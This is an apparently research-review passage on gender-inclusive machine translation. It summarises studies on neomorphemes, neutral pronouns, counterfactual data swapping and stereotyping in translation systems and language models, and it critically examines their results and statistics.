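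### Prompting for new Italian endings

Translation systems cannot learn neomorphemes from ordinary translated text, which hardly contains any. In an early workaround, Saunders and colleagues trained a system to write placeholders instead of gendered endings, so that a later step could fill in non-binary ones. Language models are a simpler option because a prompt can describe the new endings and give examples, but users do have to ask for these endings. In 2024 Vanmassenhove reported that ChatGPT never used neomorphemes on its own when translating ambiguous English sentences into Italian.

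Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, created a test called Neo-GATE to measure how well prompting works. It has 841 English sentences without gender cues, taken from Microsoft's GATE test set. The Italian reference translations have placeholders wherever gender would show, so a researcher can insert whichever endings they want to test. With asterisks, the reference for "The department chair said they might hire new professors" is:

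> L\* direttor\* del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuov\* professor\*

The scoring program looks for each marked word in the model's translation, in its masculine, feminine or new form:

coverage = words found / words marked

accuracy = words found in the new form / words found

coverage × accuracy = words found in the new form / words marked

Suppose a model correctly writes "L\* direttor\*" but then writes "nuovi docenti" (new teachers). The program finds three of the four marked words, two of them in the new form, so coverage is 75 percent, accuracy is 67 percent and the combined score is 50 percent. The program also counts new endings on words that are not marked in the reference, such as words for ordinary objects.

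Piergentili and colleagues tried four prompt formats. The simplest contained only an instruction to replace masculine and feminine endings in words that refer to people. The other three added one, four or eight worked examples. In the first of these, each example paired an English sentence with its inclusive translation. The second added a masculine translation before the inclusive one, and the third added both a masculine and a feminine translation. These extra translations were meant to show the model which parts of the sentence to change.

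The table shows each model's combined score with instructions alone, using the asterisk, followed by its best score with examples, using either type of ending. The last column shows how many unmarked words were given new endings in that best setting, apparently as a percentage of the marked words.

| Model | Instructions only | Best with examples | New endings on unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|
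| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.4% | 49.0% | 84.3% |
| Tower 7B | 0.0% | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 5.4% | 18.5% |

Examples helped every model, but the models that used the new endings most also overused them. For "They asked everyone to remain silent", Mixtral wrote "rimanerə in silenziə", putting a schwa on the verb "rimanere" (to remain) and the noun "silenzio" (silence), although neither word marks a person's gender. With a single example in one format, Mixtral produced about two such misplaced endings for every marked word.

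Some translations were better than their scores indicate. If a model chose a suitable synonym and gave it a correct new ending, the program missed the word and counted its ending as misplaced. But examples like "silenziə" are plainly wrong, and they make a text hard to read. Piergentili and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from how models split text into fragments, since an unfamiliar symbol can change how a model splits an otherwise familiar word.

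The models are now old, so these results should not be taken to show what current ones can do. The test is still useful, however. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of Italian-language challenges for language models, uses Neo-GATE for new endings and GeNTE for neutral phrasing.

### A German novel in Italian

Lardelli tested more recent systems on continuous prose, using extracts from *Schwindel*, a 2024 novel by Hengameh Yaghoobifarah. One of its protagonists, Delia, uses the German neopronouns "dey" and "demm" (roughly "they" and "them"), and the novel uses nouns such as "Kellner_in" (server), in which the underscore includes all genders. Twelve translation students in Padua used a conventional translation system for one extract and a language model for another. Lardelli examined the raw output, 12 translations from conventional systems and 16 from language models, and classified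 how each handled the words that needed an inclusive form.

| Treatment | Conventional systems (192 cases) | Language models (225 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine form | 29% | 33% |
| Masculine form | 18% | 0% |
| Pronoun left out | 34% | 16% |
| German word copied | 9% | 20% |
| Neutral rewording | 0% | 9% |
| Schwa or asterisk | 0% | 14% |
| Other | 10% | 8% |

The conventional systems changed Delia's gender from sentence to sentence. Subject pronouns are optional in Italian, so the translations often dropped "dey", but other words still showed gender. For "since they were a child", the systems omitted the pronoun but wrote "bambina" (girl). Later in the extract, all 12 translations made Delia masculine in the phrase containing "freak". Lardelli attributes the switches to the systems translating each sentence separately.

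The language models used more inclusive wording. They repeated Delia's name in place of a pronoun, wrote phrases such as "persona che fumava" (person who used to smoke), and used the schwa or asterisk in 14 percent of cases. Yet a third of their choices were feminine and none were masculine. Lardelli suggests that the names Delia and Ava, together with a scene in which the two kiss, led the models to treat the story as a romance between women.

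Most of the feminine forms were object pronouns. The models translated "demm" as feminine in more than 60 percent of cases, as in "la baciò" (kissed her), sometimes even when they used inclusive forms elsewhere. They also invented words that do not fit Italian grammar. ChatGPT combined German and Italian pronouns into "ley" and "lem", and Gemini wrote "fumator\*a" for "smoker", adding a feminine ending after the asterisk meant to replace it.

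The prompts affected the results. Eleven of the twelve students asked for inclusive or neutral language, but none asked for a particular form such as the schwa, and only one told the model about Delia's pronouns. The remaining student asked only for a translation, and the model made almost everything masculine or feminine, much as the conventional systems did. More specific instructions might have prevented some of the errors.

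The comparison between the two types of system is weaker than it appears in the table, because they translated different extracts. The language models' extract had five object pronouns, which are the hardest forms, while the conventional systems' extract had one. Ten of the twelve conventional translations also came from DeepL, so those ten are nearly repeats of one translation. The study is good evidence that these errors occur, but its percentages would probably change with another text.

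### How the wording of the source affects the translation

An organisation that already writes inclusively can choose wording that stays inclusive in translation. In *Reasoning About Gender*, Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of referring to people in Italian, using 272 sentences adapted from legal and administrative texts. Some wordings named both men and women, while others were neutral or used new endings. The researchers asked two language models to translate the sentences into German, without mentioning gender in the request. DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning first.

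For six of the wordings, the table gives the share of translations in which a human evaluator judged that the key word included all genders.

| Italian wording | Example | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | cittadinanza (citizenry) | 80% | 84% |
| Asterisk | lavorator\* (worker) | 70% | 90% |
| Noun with one fixed gender | vittima (victim) | 67% | 78% |
| Both forms in full | il lavoratore o la lavoratrice (the male or female worker) | 50% | 75% |
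| Schwa | lə lavoratorə (the worker) | 43% | 83% |
| Noun with the same form for men and women | paziente (patient) | 37% | 80% |

Across all the wordings, V3 succeeded in 51 percent of cases and R1 in 75 percent. R1 improved most on V3 with nouns such as "paziente" and "insegnante" (teacher), which do not show gender in Italian but often have gendered equivalents in German. V3 tended to use the German masculine, while R1 more often used another phrase. Each row is based on only 20 to 30 sentences, so small differences between wordings mean little.

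These scores count neutral phrasing and visible non-binary forms as equally successful, so they do not answer López's objection. When the Italian had an asterisk, V3 kept one in the German in 35 percent of cases and R1 in 70 percent. When the Italian had a schwa, R1 used a visible German form, with an asterisk or a colon, in only 36 percent of cases. Most of its successes with the schwa were neutral phrases that removed the visible reference to non-binary people. The instruction to translate without any reference to gender encouraged this.

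The models also made grammatical errors in German inclusive forms. R1 wrote "die Kandidat:in", which combines an inclusive noun with a feminine article, and turned the Italian "tutt\*" (everyone) into "All\*". Simply copying the asterisk does not work because it replaces the ending in Italian but stands between the masculine stem and the feminine ending in German.

An automatic check would have missed many of these mistakes. Di Natale and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 classify the translations. The models disagreed with the human evaluator on 12 percent of sentences overall, but on 91 and 78 percent of those that mixed forms incoherently. Anyone producing direct forms automatically would still need a person to check them.

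### What Dutch viewers thought

Daems and colleagues studied Dutch subtitles for the Netflix series *Sex Education*, in which the non-binary character Cal uses "they". Dutch has no standard equivalent, but speakers have repurposed "die", which normally means "that one" or "who", and "hen", which normally means plural "them". Netflix's human translators used such direct forms for 29 of Cal's 36 pronouns and indirect wording for the other seven. ModernMT, a commercial translation system, translated 26 of the 36 as the plural "ze" or "zij", including every "they" in subject position.

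The researchers then showed people a 90-second clip in which Cal's mother phones a radio programme for advice. Each person saw one of three versions of the subtitles, with "die", "hen" or the plural "ze" as the subject pronoun. The survey also asked them how acceptable each pronoun was for a non-binary person.

The 77 respondents ranked the plural lowest, a statistically significant result (p < 0.001). "Die" scored slightly higher than "hen", but the difference was not significant. Younger people, those familiar with non-binary people and those who favoured inclusive language objected to the plural most. Respondents aged 36 and over rated the three options much more similarly and gave "hen" slightly higher scores than "die".

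After the clip, the respondents also rated how well chosen and respectful the subtitles' words for Cal were, on a scale of 1 to 5. Daems and colleagues counted only the 46 people who had read the subtitles and correctly remembered the English and Dutch pronouns. The average score was 4.44 for "die", 3.82 for "hen" and 3.60 for the plural. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant, either for the pronouns (p = 0.14) or for the subtitles as a whole (p = 0.07).

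With so few people, that result does not mean that viewers found the versions equally good. Only 13 people rated "die" and 10 rated the plural. Their published averages and variances give:

difference = 4.44 − 3.60 = 0.84

standard error = √(0.793/13 + 1.142/10) ≈ 0.42

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.72 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one on a five-point scale. With groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was at least about 1.2 points. The general ranking could detect smaller differences because all 77 people judged all three pronouns, so each person's tendency to give high or low scores affected all three equally.

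Both results come from a narrow group. The researchers recruited through their own professional and personal networks, 70 percent of respondents were under 36, and at least a third identified as queer. The results are evidence that similar people dislike the plural for a non-binary person, but they do not establish what Dutch television audiences in general think.

Leaving out viewers who misremembered the pronoun may also have distorted the ratings, since those who hardly noticed it were probably the least bothered by it. Of the viewers who saw "hen", 23 of 24 remembered it, compared with 13 of 19 for "die" and 10 of 17 for the plural. "Die" may be popular partly because it attracts less attention, which makes it less effective at showing viewers that Cal is non-binary.

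## Whether neutralising training data reduces stereotyping

Neutralising the training data might stop a translation system from forming gender associations, whereas a rewriter applied to the system's output leaves them intact. A system links nurses with women partly because "nurse" and "she" often occur together in its training text. If a neutral rewriter had changed every "he" and "she" in that text to "they", "nurse" and "engineer" would occur with the same pronoun, and the system could not learn the link from pronouns.

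A model trained on neutralised text might still learn to associate jobs with gender from other words. "Maria is a nurse and she works nights" becomes "Maria is a nurse and they work nights", which still pairs a nurse with a woman's name. "Mother", "husband" and "Mr" also carry gender, and a rewriter that changes only pronouns and job titles leaves them in place. Gendered pronouns are so common that neutralising them could weaken the association considerably, but finding out how much would remain requires an experiment.

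The effect also depends on which language the rewriter changes. If the English side of the training data were neutralised, a system translating from Turkish into English would learn to use only "they" for a person. It would write "they are a doctor" regardless of which gender it associated with doctors, but it would also write "they" for someone the Turkish identifies as a sister.

Neutralising only the English side of English-to-Italian training data would probably make stereotyping worse. For example, the data might pair "The doctor finished her work" with "La dottoressa ha finito il suo lavoro". Changing "her" to "their" removes the only English word showing that the doctor is a woman. The system would then have to predict the gender from the occupation, which is how stereotyping arises. To avoid this, the rewriter would have to neutralise the Italian as well.

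Researchers do not appear to have trained a translation system on neutralised text and then measured its stereotyping. In 2021, the teams that built the two main English rewriters suggested using them on training data. Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, point out that this was speculation and that neither team specified what problem the data would solve.

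A direct test would train one system from scratch on neutralised text and another on the unaltered version. Researchers would then check whether each system associates occupations with gender, for example by translating the Turkish "kardeş" (sibling) as "sister" for a nurse and "brother" for an engineer. Counting pronouns in the output would not be enough, because the system trained on neutral English would hardly ever write "he" or "she".

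### Neutral endings in German and Spanish

Saunders and colleagues added neutral sentences to a translation system's training, but they did not remove the gendered ones. They gave existing English–German and English–Spanish systems extra training on a small set of simple sentences. Alongside "the trainer finished his work" and "the trainer finished her work", they included "the trainer finished their work", with this Spanish translation:

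> DEF entrenadorW_END terminó su trabajo

Spanish has no established neutral article or ending, so "DEF" stands for the article and "W_END" for the ending. In some versions of the data, a tag after the English noun also marked the person as masculine, feminine or neutral. The researchers tested the systems on 1,826 WinoMT sentences after changing the pronoun in each to "they". The table gives the share of sentences in which the right person received the neutral form.

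| Extra training | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Neutral sentences without tags | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| Best version with tags | 27.3% | 56.5% |

Without tags, the Spanish system barely improved. "Su" can mean "his", "her" or "their", so the Spanish translations did little to teach the system to use the English pronoun. The German data had a placeholder for the pronoun too, which marked the difference. But the best German version also extended the neutral form to the other person in the sentence much more often than before, while the best Spanish version hardly did.

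These scores measure whether a system writes the correct ending when the English has "they". A system could do this perfectly and still translate every nurse as female when the English has no pronoun. This is the only test on which Saunders and colleagues report results for the systems trained on neutral sentences, so the experiment provides no evidence about stereotyping.

### Teaching a system to write "one"

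Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, trained a translation system to use a neutral pronoun where it would otherwise have guessed the gender. They translated 3,950 sentences into six genderless languages. Each mentions a man and a woman, then uses a pronoun for one of them. For example, the Turkish "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" says that Sally and Adam are rivals and that one of them runs faster. The pronoun "o" could refer to either person, so the correct English for the second sentence is "One runs faster". Zahraei and Emami chose "one" because readers could take "they" to mean both people.

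About 40 percent of the sentences in the data were not neutral, because the context identifies the person and the English uses "he" or "she". For example, if an uncle is an astronaut and an aunt is a chef, the one who cooks in zero gravity is the uncle, so the English uses "he".

Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART-50, an open multilingual translation model, on 1,810 of these sentences, each in three variations. The table shows the model's choice of pronoun in test sentences where a stereotype could influence the translation, averaged over the six languages. The remaining translations contained "they" or another pronoun, or were incomplete.

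| mBART-50 | "She" | "He" | "One" | "He" for each "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.1% | 51.3% | 0.7% | 1.46 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.4% | 3.3% | 93.4% | 1.37 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated guessed pronouns in these sentences. It also worked for Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training data. When the context identified the person, the model's accuracy rose from about 42 to 79 percent, so it was not simply writing "one" everywhere.

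It is less clear that the underlying association weakened. The fine-tuned model still used a gendered pronoun in about 270 of 4,800 translations, and the ratio of "he" to "she" in those was almost as high as before. This would be expected if the model had learned when to write "one" but kept its old preference in the remaining cases. However, those remaining sentences may be unusual, and the ratio does not separate stereotyping from a masculine default.

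Separating the two requires comparing different stereotypes. Zahraei and Emami did this for Google Translate, which wrote "he" 5.9 times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership and 2.8 times as often in sentences about traits associated with women. They don't report this comparison for the fine-tuned model.

The test sentences also closely resemble the training sentences, since all of them mention one man and one woman. "O bir doktor" mentions only one person, and "One is a doctor" would be a poor translation of it. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at ordinary translation, lowering its COMET score by between 0.14 and 0.21 in all six languages.

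### Language models trained on neutral English

The closest test of neutralised text comes from research on language models. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, searched a large sample of web text for nouns with unnecessary gender markers and compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral words, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter". They used this list and the one from NeuTral Rewriter to replace gendered nouns in news, web and Wikipedia text, and kept only the lines in which a noun had changed, about 514,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

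They made two versions of this text. In one, they neutralised only the nouns, so "He told newsmen at the scene" became "He told reporters at the scene". In the other, they also neutralised the pronouns with NeuTral Rewriter, giving "They told reporters at the scene". They fine-tuned three models on each version, for either one or three passes through the text.

The main test was the gender section of CrowS-Pairs, which has 262 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in words that indicate gender, and one better fits a stereotype, such as that women cannot drive. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no overall preference.

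| Model | Before | Neutral nouns, 1 pass | Nouns and pronouns, 1 pass | Neutral nouns, 3 passes | Nouns and pronouns, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 | 54.96 | 54.96 | 54.58 | 54.20 |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.73 | 51.15 | 50.76 | 51.91 | 51.91 |
| RoBERTa | 60.15 | 50.19 | 56.32 | 52.87 | 49.04 |

Every fine-tuned model scored closer to 50 than its original. But with only 262 pairs, each score has a standard error of about three points:

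√(0.5 × 0.5 / 262) ≈ 0.031

The changes for GPT-2 and PHI-1.5 are at most five points and could be noise. RoBERTa's largest drop, from 60.15 to 49.04, is an improvement on about 29 pairs. The drop is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of this size, so it is probably not just chance, although the largest of 12 changes is more likely to be this big by chance than a single change would be.

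Comparing text that has only neutral nouns with text that also has neutral pronouns is the most important test of the hypothesis. If pronouns were the main source of the association, neutralising them should have lowered the scores further. The scores for GPT-2 and PHI-1.5 hardly changed. RoBERTa's was 6.1 points higher with neutral pronouns after one pass and 3.8 points lower after three. Averaged across all six comparisons, neutral pronouns made effectively no difference, raising the score by 0.3 points.

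A second test gave conflicting results. RedditBias contains sentences from the discussion site Reddit, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning", paired with versions about the other gender. The score compares how predictable the two versions are to a model, and a negative value indicates stereotyping. PHI-1.5 scored −1.83 before fine-tuning and got worse in all four fine-tuned versions, reaching −2.72 in one. With neutral pronouns, RoBERTa went from −0.50 to −2.62 after one pass but to +0.22 after three. Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that such measures often disagree and that other researchers have found flaws in CrowS-Pairs.

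The experiment also tests something slightly different from the original hypothesis, because all three models had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text. Fine-tuning them can show whether a little neutral text weakens an existing association, but not whether a model trained only on neutral text would have formed it.

### What the neutral text taught GPT-2

Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, examined the fine-tuned GPT-2 more closely. They measured the probability it assigned to "men", "women" and "people" as the next word in unfinished passages. In one example, the first sentence describes athletes waiting on some steps, and the second begins "It was obvious that some of the".

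The researchers replaced "athletes" with "sportsmen", "sportswomen" and many other nouns, and ran a singular version with "he", "she" and "they". In the singular, the fine-tuned model strongly preferred "they", even after "sportswoman", because it had learned the new pronoun so thoroughly that it ignored the gender cue. They concluded that fewer pronouns should be replaced in future training data.

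The model fine-tuned on neutral text gave the highest probability to "men" after neutral plural nouns such as "athletes", while the models without this fine-tuning generally gave it to "people". Bartl and colleagues had expected neutral text to make "people" more likely and to bring the probabilities of "men" and "women" closer together.

This result supports the idea that a model can learn gender from the words that neutralisation leaves unchanged. The word list changed "newsmen" to "reporters" but did not change "men". If an article about newsmen later called them "the men", the neutralised version would link "reporters" with "men". Neutralising a noun could therefore transfer the old association to the new word. Bartl and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits a model that uses "they" readily and still associates athletes with men.

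### Whether the neutral wording caused the change

Bartl and Leavy compared their fine-tuned models with the originals. They did not fine-tune a model on the same text without the neutral wording, so some of RoBERTa's improvement may have come from the extra training itself. Research on counterfactual swapping shows that this kind of comparison can be misleading.

Swapping also aims to break the link between occupation and gender by giving every female nurse in the data a male counterpart. Unlike neutralising, swapping keeps "she" in the source paired with feminine words in the translation, so the system can still learn to follow a gender cue. But when a sentence has no cue, even a perfectly balanced system has to produce either a masculine or a feminine form.

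In translation data, both the source sentence and its translation have to change. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) swapped the gendered words in English sentences and translated the results with their existing system. They fine-tuned systems on this data and, as a control, on the unswapped sentences alone. The table gives WinoMT accuracy, with ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles, in brackets.

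| Extra training | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% (13.4) | 49.6% (2.0) | 51.3% (26.4) |
| Unswapped sentences | 60.7% (15.6) | 53.0% (10.8) | 53.6% (31.7) |
| Unswapped and swapped sentences | 64.0% (12.4) | 52.8% (1.9) | 48.3% (24.0) |
| 388 template sentences | 78.3% (6.5) | 68.6% (−8.7) | 65.7% (20.2) |

In Spanish, extra training improved accuracy by about three points whether or not the sentences were swapped, so the swapping contributed nothing. Swapping helped a little in German and did harm in Hebrew.

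ΔS was lower with swapped sentences than with unswapped ones in all three languages, but this is partly misleading. A system that translates nearly everyone as masculine gets about half of both the stereotypical and the non-stereotypical roles right, which brings ΔS close to zero. The original Spanish system had a ΔS of only 2.0 because it produced more than six masculine forms for every feminine one. In Spanish and Hebrew, the swapped data also widened the gap between men and women compared with the control. Only the German result looks like a real, though small, reduction in stereotyping.

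One likely reason for the weak results is that a biased system translated the swapped sentences and reproduced its own errors in the new data. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* addresses this by filtering a system's translations of gender-balanced text before training on them. The 2021 paper found that this improved gender accuracy in several languages.

The 388 template sentences, which had checked translations, worked far better. They covered 194 occupations, each once as a man and once as a woman, as in "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". The extra training made general translation worse, but Saunders and Byrne avoided most of the loss by keeping the original system's translation and letting the retrained system choose only among masculine and feminine forms of its words. Applying this method to Microsoft's German translations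 raised accuracy from 74 to 82 percent and reduced ΔS from 30.2 to 4.0.

### Better swaps, but the same blind spot

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) changed the grammatical gender of existing translations instead of generating new ones. "Le soldat allemand est très content" (the German soldier is very happy) became "La soldate allemande est très contente". A statistical model identified the other words that had to agree with the noun, and dictionaries supplied most of the new forms.

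They fine-tuned systems on between 413 and 1,041 sentence pairs for each language, with little loss of translation quality:

| From English into | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ΔS before | ΔS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.8% | 77.2% | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| French | 53.5% | 70.6% | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Italian | 41.2% | 57.3% | 16.9 | 8.2 |

In Spanish, accuracy rose by 22 points for stereotypical roles and 23 points for non-stereotypical ones. The system became much better at using the pronoun in the source, but the accuracy gap between the two kinds of role hardly changed. French and Italian improved on both measures. Naik and colleagues did not fine-tune a system on the unswapped sentences alone, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from swapping.

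Some swaps introduced new errors. In "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", "he" refers to someone other than the reporter. The program changed "he" to "she" in English and made the reporter feminine in French, but left the French "il" (he) in place. From pairs like this, the French system learned to translate "she" as "il". It also often made both people in a sentence feminine when only one was a woman, the same overgeneralisation that Saunders and colleagues found.

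Naik and colleagues worked only on sentences that reveal a person's gender, so their results don't show whether swapping changes what a system writes when a sentence gives no clue to gender.

Annotation is an alternative to swapping. Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, labelled English words with the grammatical gender of the corresponding words in the translation. A system trained on this data does not have to infer a secretary's gender from the occupation, because the label provides it. The researchers found that these systems relied less on stereotypes when information about the person's gender was available. Neutralising the English source does almost the opposite, because it removes that information.

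### Singular "they" in grammar correction

Neutral training data has a clearer benefit when the aim is to make a system accept singular "they". Grammar checkers sometimes treat it as a mistake and change "I asked Alex their phone number" to "I asked Alex his phone number". Lund and colleagues at Grammarly took 195 test sentences with "he" or "she" and made a second version of each with "they". GECToR, a grammar correction system, scored 58.3 percent on the originals and 48.7 percent on the versions with "they". The score is F0.5, which combines the share of corrections that were right with the share of errors caught, giving more weight to the first.

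They then fine-tuned GECToR on 2.2 million sentences, either alone or with another 50,000 containing singular "they". To create those 50,000, they changed a pronoun only if the text made clear that it referred to one person. This avoids the many plural-looking uses of "they" that can appear when a rewriter neutralises every pronoun.

| Fine-tuning data | Score with "he" or "she" | Score with "they" | Outputs that mishandled "they" |
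|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 56.3% | 50.5% | 32 |
| Original and "they" sentences | 55.7% | 54.3% | 8 |

Each score is an average over ten training runs. Both versions of GECToR were trained on the original 2.2 million sentences, a control that Bartl and Leavy's experiment lacks. The improvement can therefore be attributed to the added "they" sentences, which made up only about 2 percent of the data. A developer who wants a system to use "they" may not need to neutralise all of its training text, and would avoid teaching it to ignore "sportswoman", which the fine-tuned GPT-2 learned to do.

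The experiment does not measure whether GECToR associates occupations with gender. Lund and colleagues also tried swapping masculine and feminine words, but the system's scores for the two already differed by less than one point, and swapping made no significant difference.

### Larger models

The largest models that Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is very small by current standards. There is no known repetition of their experiment on a much larger model. As measured by RedditBias, neutral text also had the least effect on PHI-1.5, the newest of the three models, so there is little reason to assume that results from older models apply to newer ones.

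Newer work has focused on teaching models to write inclusively. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) trains language models to proofread and to translate between Polish and English, using a set of Polish texts that experts made gender-inclusive. A model could learn these forms and still keep its gender associations, just as mBART-50 learned to write "one" but kept its preference for "he". *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, cites research suggesting that text can appear neutral without representing genders equally.

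Bartl and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, but did not fine-tune it on neutral text. The model's most probable continuation after a neutral plural noun such as "athletes" was "people", but "men" was three times as probable as "women". After a neutral singular noun such as "athlete", "he" was more than eight times as probable as "they".

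## Whether stereotypes still decide what current systems write

If neutral wording removes stereotyping from a system's output, the system should use it as often for engineers as for nurses. Otherwise, stereotypes may still affect when the system writes neutrally.

Take an invented system that translates 100 sentences about a nurse and 100 about an engineer, all without a gender cue. It neutralises 80 percent of the nurse sentences and 20 percent of the engineer sentences, and writes "he" in the rest:

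| Occupation | "They" | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Engineer | 20 | 80 | 0 |

A system could translate half of its sentences about engineers and nurses neutrally and use "he" in the rest, with four male engineers for every male nurse. A researcher who counted only gendered pronouns would find "he" every time for both occupations, which looks like a masculine default without stereotyping. To detect the stereotype, the researcher would have to compare how often each occupation is translated neutrally.

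A system could produce this pattern by writing "they" whenever "he" and "she" are about equally likely. If the system favours "he" by default, that would happen more often for nurses than for engineers, because the association of nurses with women offsets the default.

### Twenty-one systems and five ways to be neutral

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, checked whether stereotypes affect how often systems write neutrally. They used translations from English into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish that 21 systems produced for WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual machine translation competition.

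The test sentences are short dialogues with adjectives that may need a gender in the translation. In "'I'm stubborn', I said to him", the speaker's gender is open. If the speaker says "you're stubborn" instead, "him" shows that the adjective describes a man. Dawkins and colleagues looked up each translated adjective in a dictionary to see whether its form was masculine, feminine or neutral. Across 17,966 adjectives they found five neutral strategies:

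| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Adjective with one form for men and women | "fit" as Spanish "fuerte" (strong) |
| Neuter ending, which Icelandic and Czech do not normally use for people | "cautious" as Icelandic "varkárt" |
| Another part of speech | "fit" as Spanish "en forma" (in shape) |
| English word copied | "fit" as "fit" |
| Both endings shown | "fit" as Spanish "musculos(o/a)" (muscular) |

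Many translations were neutral even when the English made the person's gender clear: 39 percent on average in Spanish and 19 percent in Czech and Icelandic. This was mostly because the adjective happened to have only one form. To find out whether systems were responding to open gender, the researchers therefore measured a change:

neutral response = neutral share when gender is open − neutral share when gender is known

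When "I" or "you" did not specify gender, each system's share of neutral forms changed by at most three percentage points. Most systems wrote more masculine forms instead. In Czech, for example, Llama 3 70B's masculine share rose from 45 to 77 percent.

Singular "they" had more effect. When the narration referred to the speaker as "they", Claude 3.5's share of neutral output in Icelandic rose from 22 to 40 percent and Aya 23's from 30 to 38 percent. In Czech, three systems gained seven or eight percentage points, while no system showed a clear change in Spanish. Claude's increase came from giving both masculine and feminine endings, which leaves out non-binary people.

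### Stereotypes and the neutral share

To test the effect of stereotypes, Dawkins and colleagues used sentences of the form "'I think I'm stubborn', I said", with or without an adverb such as "gently" or "brusquely". Neither adverb reveals the speaker's gender, but people associate "gently" with women and "brusquely" with men. The table gives the results for the three system–language pairs they single out as most affected, and for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic. ONLINE-W is an anonymised commercial service.

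| System and language | Masculine forms, "male" adverb | Masculine forms, "female" adverb | Neutral forms, "male" adverb | Neutral forms, "female" adverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Czech | 78% | 48% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-4, Icelandic | 47% | 24% | 21% | 22% |
| ONLINE-W, Spanish | 51% | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5, Icelandic | 70% | 52% | 25% | 31% |

The adverbs shifted translations between masculine and feminine but barely changed the share of neutral ones, unlike in the invented example. Dawkins and colleagues infer that a system selects an adjective first and its gender afterwards.

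The steady neutral share is less reassuring than it seems. In sentences with "I", no system was using neutral wording in response to the unspecified gender, so the share mainly reflects how many adjectives have a single form. A system that neutralised on purpose might still do so selectively.

Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, which had the strongest response to "they", also had the largest gap in neutral forms between the two kinds of adverb. The gap was six points, in the same direction as in the invented example. With 390 sentences for each kind of adverb, its standard error is roughly

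√(0.25 × 0.75 / 390 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 390) ≈ 0.032

The gap is about twice that. But it is the largest among 46 system–language pairs, so it could easily be chance.

The sentences with "they" would be a more direct test, because they describe the speaker in stereotyped terms such as "pretty nurse" or "strong doctor", but Dawkins and colleagues report only the combined result. There are 176 of these sentences, enough to detect a gap as large as the invented 60 points but not a small one.

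### Defaults and requests for alternatives

In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) tested ten occupations held mostly by women in the United States, ten held mostly by men and ten with a more even mix. They put each into a sentence such as "The assistant finished the work", then added adjectives such as "clever", "pleasant" or "shy". DeepL and Google Translate translated the sentences in February 2025, and GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B in March 2025.

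On average across Greek, German and Spanish, 77 percent of GPT-4o's translations were masculine, compared with 71 percent for Google Translate, 70 percent for DeepL and 66 percent for EuroLLM. EuroLLM's figure is lower partly because it made more errors. None of the Greek translations were neutral, and hardly any of the German or Spanish ones were. In Dutch, between 60 and 75 percent were neutral, because most Dutch job titles have one form that people use for everyone.

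In the other three languages, the male-dominated and mixed occupations, which made up two-thirds of the total, came out masculine 87 to 93 percent of the time, whatever the adjective. Only the female-dominated occupations varied much, and they were less likely to come out masculine when the adjective was "pleasant" or "shy". Stereotypes therefore mattered mainly for that third of the occupations.

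The researchers also changed "the work" to "their work", which should have encouraged neutral translations but had the opposite effect in Dutch. Only 7 percent of DeepL's translations were neutral, 17 percent of EuroLLM's and none of Google's, although 70 percent of GPT-4o's still were. Dutch "kapper" (hairdresser) is neutral, but the systems often wrote "zijn werk" (his work) when "het werk" (the work) would have kept the sentence neutral.

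Hackenbuchner and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to give every possible gender alternative for 30 sentences without adjectives. The shares below do not add up to 100 percent because some translations contained errors or combined masculine and feminine forms.

| Language | Translations per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 2% |
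| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 8% |
| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 54% |

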